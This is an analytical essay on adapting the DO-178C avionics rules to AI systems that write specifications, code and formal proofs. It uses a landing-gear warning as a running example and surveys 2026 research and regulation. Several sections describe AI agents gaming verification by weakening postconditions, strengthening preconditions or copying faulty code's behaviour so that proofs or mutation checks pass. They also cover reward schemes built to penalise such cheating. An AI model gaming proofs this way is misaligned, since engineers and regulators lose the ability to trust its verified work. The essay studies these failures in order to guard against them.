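A specification copied from faulty code can look just like one written from a requirement, so a rule has to control how the specification is made, as DO-178C does for tests. The table shows the DO-178C rule adapted to a single AI system that writes the specification, the code and the proof. The adapted rule has no official standing, although researchers proposed several of its parts separately in 2026.

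| Clause | What it requires | Closest avionics practice |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Every top-level precondition and postcondition traces to a statement of intent that nobody made from the code | Test cases come from requirements |
| Order | The specification is final before coding starts, and a failed proof may not change it without a return to the requirement | Airbus writes its contracts before the code |
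| Separation | Whoever writes the specification and the checking examples does not see the code | Independence |
| Coverage | Every gap in the specification's strength has an explanation | Structural coverage analysis |

*Checking examples* are inputs with expected results, such as T1 to T5, that a team uses to test the specification itself.

The order and separation clauses are stricter than DO-178C, which at Level C lets one engineer write the low-level requirement, the code and the tests. One reason to be stricter with a model is that, in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, models that saw the faulty code wrote tests that caught far fewer faults. Hiding a file from a model is also much cheaper than hiring a second engineer.

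### Tracing each clause to a source

Preconditions need a source as much as postconditions do. The precondition that a valid height lies between 0 and 2,500 feet could trace to the sensor's data sheet. The precondition that `height_valid` is true has no source, because H2 states what the warning must do when the reading is invalid.

Some parts of a specification will go beyond the top-level requirements. The team can treat these parts as derived requirements, which need a recorded reason, and "the code does this" would not count as a reason.

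Published standards make good sources because other people wrote them before the code existed. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software in SPARK from such standards. Proof ruled out whole classes of defect but missed some mistakes, which the developers caught with standard test vectors (published inputs with their correct outputs), interoperability tests and human review of the specifications. One defect, in an encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, came from the gap between a standard's prose and its formal version. The paper suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications themselves.

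Industry is also interested in using AI to write requirements from code. In *AI-Based Tooling*, a talk at a workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, Charrier (2026) describes identifying what existing code is for and writing requirements from it as one valuable use of AI. Under the source clause, such a requirement would only be a draft until somebody who knows about landing gear accepted it on grounds other than the code. Romanski and colleagues recommend the same safeguard for reverse engineering.

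### What may come from the code

Much of what a verifier needs can safely come from the code. Suppose the gear warning adds up its last four height readings in order to average them:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < 4:
    total = total + reading[i]
    i = i + 1
```

To prove anything about this loop, the verifier needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here, the invariant is that `total` equals the sum of the first `i` readings and `i` is at most 4. Nobody could write this from H1, because `total` and `i` exist only in the code.

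The verifier checks that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies the result is the sum of all four readings when the loop ends. The proof fails if the invariant is false, or if it is true but useless, such as "0 equals 0", so a bad invariant can't get a wrong program accepted. The same is true of a *lemma*, a supporting statement, as long as the model proves it separately.

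Contracts for internal functions are also fairly safe to derive from the code. If the warning calls a function that computes the average, the verifier checks that the function meets its contract and that the warning's own proof holds when it relies only on that contract. If the contract was copied from a faulty averaging function, the warning's proof would normally fail. The top-level function is used by the aircraft and crew, and nothing inside the proof calls it, so no other proof tests its contract. That contract therefore needs a source outside the code.

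Definitions are an exception. If the postcondition refers to `WarningCorrect`, anyone who can edit its definition can change what the proof means. Such definitions belong to the specification, and all four clauses apply to them.

### When a proof fails

Suppose the postcondition comes straight from H1, but the code uses the average height. In a fast descent the aircraft may be at 480 feet while the average is still 520, so the warning is off when H1 requires it to be on, and the proof fails. A model could make the proof succeed by rewriting the postcondition to refer to the average.

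That might be the right decision, because a flickering warning is of little use to a crew. But it delays the warning, and the people responsible for the aircraft have to decide whether to accept the delay. If they do, they change H1 first and then the postcondition. The order clause also allows a correction when somebody compares the specification with the requirement and finds a mistake. Such mistakes are common enough to need a procedure, since half of the human-written specifications in CLEVER had errors.

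*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes enforcing the order by making the specification files read-only while agents write the code and the proof. The paper rates the risk of an agent tampering with the specification as high. Its example of an agent weakening a precondition to get a difficult proof through is backwards, because weakening a precondition makes a proof harder. The agent would instead strengthen the precondition or weaken the postcondition.

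*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, contains a working version of the order clause. They trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In each task, the model receives a specification, then writes the code and the proof annotations, such as loop invariants, with up to 20 turns with a live verifier.

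After every submission, a program extracts the specification and compares it with the original. The submission fails if any clause is weaker, stronger, missing or new. Another check looks for statements that the verifier would accept without proof. The scores make cheating unattractive:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| A partial proof of the original specification | 0 to 1 |
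| A complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

Partial credit depends on how many of the required statements the verifier could prove. The researchers count the required statements before the model starts, so it cannot earn credit by setting itself easier ones. By the researchers' own figures, submitting nothing scores higher than faking a proof but lower than altering the specification, although they describe it as scoring higher than any dishonest attempt.

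The tasks remained practical with the specification fixed. Training raised the score of a model with 35 billion parameters from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-PROOF. A program counted only if it passed the verifier and both checks. Claude Opus 4.7, without this training, scored 97.6% and 97.3% respectively.

However, a fixed specification protects only the program that the verifier checks. In another experiment, the model also had to repair the real Python project. It completed the proof in 88.1% of cases, but its repair passed the project's hidden tests in only 72.5%, because the proof was about a separate program that modelled the required behaviour. The environment also provides no way to return to the requirement when a specification is wrong, so the model can only prove the specification or fail. That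 is reasonable in training, but a real project would need a way to report the problem.

### Designing the code and the specification together

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, object to writing the code and the specification separately, because a verifier often cannot prove a correct program if the code is awkward to reason about or the specification refers to facts the code never makes explicit. Their system, VeriGen-C, writes the C code first and then a specification based on both the requirement and the code. If the proof fails, it can revise the specification, including the postcondition, and after repeated failures it can revise the code as well.

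The difficulty is real, but their main example does not show that the top-level postcondition has to depend on the code. The example program finds the first position of a number in a list. One version steps through memory with a pointer, and the verifier proves 10 of the 19 statements it needs. Another uses an ordinary counter, with invariants that describe the part of the list already searched, and the verifier proves all 24. Both versions have the same postconditions, and only the code and the invariants had to fit together.

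The avionics distinction between high-level and low-level requirements is useful here. A team can fix the top-level contract, which states H1 and H2, and let the model design the code, the internal contracts and the invariants together. If even the form of the top-level contract makes the proof difficult, the model can write an easier version, Pre′ and Post′, and prove two things for every input x and output y:

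if Pre(x), then Pre′(x)

if Pre(x) and Post′(x, y), then Post(x, y)

Any program that satisfies the easier contract then also satisfies the original, so nobody needs to change the original.

The VeriGen-C results show the danger of revising the code and the specification together. The researchers compared VeriGen-C with a version that did this after every failed proof, and counted the proved contracts that stated only general properties, such as memory safety, and nothing about the task itself.

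| Problem set | Proved by VeriGen-C | Of these, nothing about the task | Proved with immediate joint revision | Of these, nothing about the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X (164 tasks) | 95 | 9 (9.5%) | 80 | 36 (45.0%) |
| FM-Bench (70 tasks) | 61 | 0 | 58 | 46 (79.3%) |
| LiveCodeBench Lite (201 tasks) | 142 | 8 (5.6%) | 128 | 58 (45.3%) |

On FM-Bench, the two versions proved nearly the same number of programs, but most of the contracts produced by immediate joint revision were almost empty. This result supports the order clause only indirectly, because neither version kept the postcondition fixed.

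VeriGen-C relies on a later check to catch contracts that are too weak. An expert agreed with the check's decision to accept or reject in 290 of 298 cases. But the check accepts a contract that covers just one branch of the requirement, so it would probably accept the weak gear specification, which requires only that the warning be off at 500 feet or more with the gear locked.

Another experiment suggests that a model has many ways to make a program provable even when the specification is fixed. In *Vero* (2026), agents either proved statements about a given program or wrote their own program for the same specifications. The researchers examined five cases in which an agent chose a different algorithm and completed every proof. In these cases, the agents proved all 250 specifications with their own code, but only 201 with the code they were given. The researchers selected these cases from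 the successes, so they are not typical. In 17 other cases, the agents proved everything about the given code but not about their own, mostly because they left some proofs unattempted.

An AI system that is free to choose the code may choose an algorithm that is easy to reason about but slow, so the specification has to include speed if it matters. For one task in *Vero*, agents replaced the reference algorithm with one that tries every possible ordering and picks the best. With 15 items, there are already more than a trillion orderings.

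### Hiding the code from the specification writer

Two systems from October 2026 use part of the separation clause. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), whose principle is "Nobody marks their own work", assigns intent, specification and code to different roles. A separate model call then judges the result without seeing what its author said about it.

*SpecGuard* (2026) looks for programming tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions, since an agent can pass such tests only by departing from the description. One agent writes a formal specification from the description and the existing code. It does not see the tests, because a specification based on a faulty test would contain the same fault. The system separately translates the tests into logic, with instructions not to correct them. If the specification and the translated tests conflict, Lean confirms that any program that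 follows the specification must fail a test. Hiding the tests from the specification writer applies the reasoning of the separation clause to tests, but the writer still reads the code, so a bug there could affect the specification.

If the code is completely hidden, the model has to guess names, as it did in the study by Bodicoat and colleagues. The specification writer therefore needs the *interface*, which is the names, types and units of the inputs and outputs. For the gear warning, the writer would be told that `height_ft` is a number in feet and `height_valid` is true or false, but would not see the line that sets `warning`.

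A more serious objection is that the same model can misread the requirement twice. A fresh conversation hides the code from the model, but a model that tends to read "above the ground" as "above sea level" may do so in both conversations. The Spec Growth Engine lets one model play every role, so separating the roles does not remove this risk.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests giving one specification to two independent models and comparing the programs they write, because a difference reveals an ambiguity. A team could apply this one step earlier by having two models each write a postcondition from H1. A tool could then search for a situation in which the postconditions give different results, such as an aircraft 200 feet above an airfield that is 2,000 feet above sea level. A person can decide whether the warning should sound there without reading formal logic.

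Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may share the same misreading. *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program independently, has the same weakness. *The Prover Is the Judge* recommends independent agents to avoid shared assumptions, but leaves open how often their faults would coincide. It points out that cheap agents would at least make this easy to test.

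People can supply some of the independence. An engineer who has never used a proof language can still write examples T1 to T5 from H1 and H2. If that engineer has seen neither the code nor the formal specification, the examples are more likely to expose a mistake by the model.

### Explaining gaps in strength

The coverage clause starts from the measurements that show a specification to be weak, such as a surviving mutant or an input with two permitted outputs. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* already proposes checks for vacuity and mutation of the specification before human review. The avionics rule adds the requirement to explain what these checks find. Its four causes carry over fairly well:

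| Cause in avionics | Counterpart for a specification | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | The requirement covers something that the postcondition leaves out | Writes the missing clause from the requirement and repeats the proof |
| Missing requirement | The code does something necessary that no requirement mentions | Asks the people responsible for the requirements |
| Extraneous code | The code does something that nobody wants | Removes it |
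| Deactivated code | A precondition excludes behaviour meant for another configuration | Shows that the precondition holds in flight |

The list needs two additions, because a requirement may leave a choice open on purpose, and a mutation may have no effect on what the program does.

The clause forbids closing a gap by copying behaviour from the code, as test C4 did. If a model is told to strengthen the gear specification until no mutant survives, copying the code's behaviour is the quickest way to do it.

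*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* has a similar check in plain language. A reviewer checks whether the specification describes each error condition and each call to an outside tool or service in the generated code, and treats any that are missing as gaps. But the paper also advises treating undescribed behaviour as intentionally undefined. The avionics rule is stricter because it requires somebody to find out whether the omission was intentional.

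### If the AI also writes the requirements

The source clause assumes that H1 exists independently of the code. But if a model wrote both H1 and the code, a perfect chain of links may lead back only to the model's own guess. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) already presents a system in which language models generate both high-level and low-level requirements for airborne software. *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* describes an approach in which generative AI drafts requirements in a structured notation and formal tools then analyse them.

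Such tools can find a contradiction between H1 and H2, or an input that neither covers, but they cannot detect that 500 feet is the wrong height, because nothing in the requirements contradicts it.

Bender, Maibaum and colleagues (2011), in *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification*, explain why proof can't fully check requirements. Checking them means comparing them with the real world, which raises questions that people can generally settle only by argument. Their example is the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada, where developers completely verified tens of thousands of lines of shutdown-system code against its formal requirements. The safety case for the regulator still needed much more than that proof.

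The chain therefore has to end with people who know what the aircraft needs and are responsible for the decision. A model may draft H1, but these people have to decide that 500 feet gives the crew enough time, and that a false alarm in cruise is better than no alarm near the ground. They would base that decision on things like descent rates, pilots' reaction times and accident reports.

Such a review is much smaller than a review of the code, since H1 and H2 are two short sentences. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words, or about 15 minutes of reading. But a reviewer can easily approve a plausible draft without noticing what is missing. For example, neither H1 nor H2 covers a gear sensor that sticks at "locked". Asking the reviewer to list the dangerous situations before seeing the draft may help.

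### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Aviation specialists have also tried to state what approval requires without prescribing a method. An international working group, which grew out of workshops sponsored by the FAA, developed three *Overarching Properties*. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA document, explains them in detail, and Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give the exact wording and correct some misconceptions. In plain terms, the properties are:

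| Property | What must be true | For the gear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The recorded behaviour is correct and complete compared with what the stakeholders want | H1 and H2 describe the warning that the aircraft needs |
| Correctness | The implementation does what the record states, in all foreseeable operating conditions | The code meets H1 and H2 |
| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the record does not require has no unacceptable effect | Test mode cannot silence the warning in flight |

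A proof contributes mainly to correctness. A specification copied from faulty code fails on intent, however good the proof is, because intent compares the specification with what people want. The source clause serves the same purpose as intent. The coverage clause is closer to innocuity, although innocuity is more lenient than DO-178C about extra code and would allow a leftover debugging line that did no harm.

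The properties describe the finished product, so they do not include the order or separation clauses. A team could write the specification last and still show that it matches what the stakeholders want. The two clauses are only precautions against a likely way of getting the specification wrong, and a team with strong independent evidence of intent would need them less.

The Overarching Properties also settle where the chain ends, through an assumption that the stakeholders know enough to say what they want. An applicant has to state this assumption but not justify it. The assumption is reasonable for an aircraft manufacturer but much less safe for somebody who types one sentence into a coding assistant.

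Holloway makes clear that the properties are not official guidance, but people still use them. One study applied them to a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. According to Daw and Holloway, the study showed innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness because of doubts about whether the data were representative. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the properties to machine learning at Level A. Both cases concern AI that runs on the aircraft, not AI that writes ordinary software for it.

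### What EASA and the FAA say

Most of EASA's current work also concerns AI on board or in operations. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with generative AI to follow. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation.

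Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that AI tools are a separate strand of the agency's work. EASA (2026) gives its clearest statement on them in a paper prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities. A tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

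Under this principle, an AI system could write the gear warning code without being qualified if engineers fully verified the code by other means. It is less clear how the principle applies if the same system also writes the tests or the specification. The paper does not define "independently", so it leaves open whether a second conversation with the same model would be enough, or whether the expected results must come from a requirement. It does warn that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

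Charrier doubts that AI tools fit the present qualification process, which requires predictable results, and concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. In June 2026, ELISA (2026), the project behind the Linux workshop, listed a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also listed ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American aviation standard on AI planned for publication at the end of 2026.

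The FAA appears to have published nothing specific on whether applicants may use generative AI to write airborne software or its tests. The general principles in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety include working within existing safety requirements and treating AI as a tool, not a person, so that responsibility stays clearly assigned. JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026), a consultancy's reading of FAA policy on AI-based aircraft design, expects the agency to treat AI output as design data that must meet the existing rules, not as a substitute for engineering judgement. For software, that would presumably mean that DO-178C applies in full whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

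The agency has been more specific about its own staff's use of AI. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) set an interim policy for employees and contractors, due to end in March 2026. The policy barred them from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision (AIN, 2025). In November 2026, Daleo (2026) reported in *Bedford* that the FAA's administrator had named certification projects as a possible use of AI by the agency.
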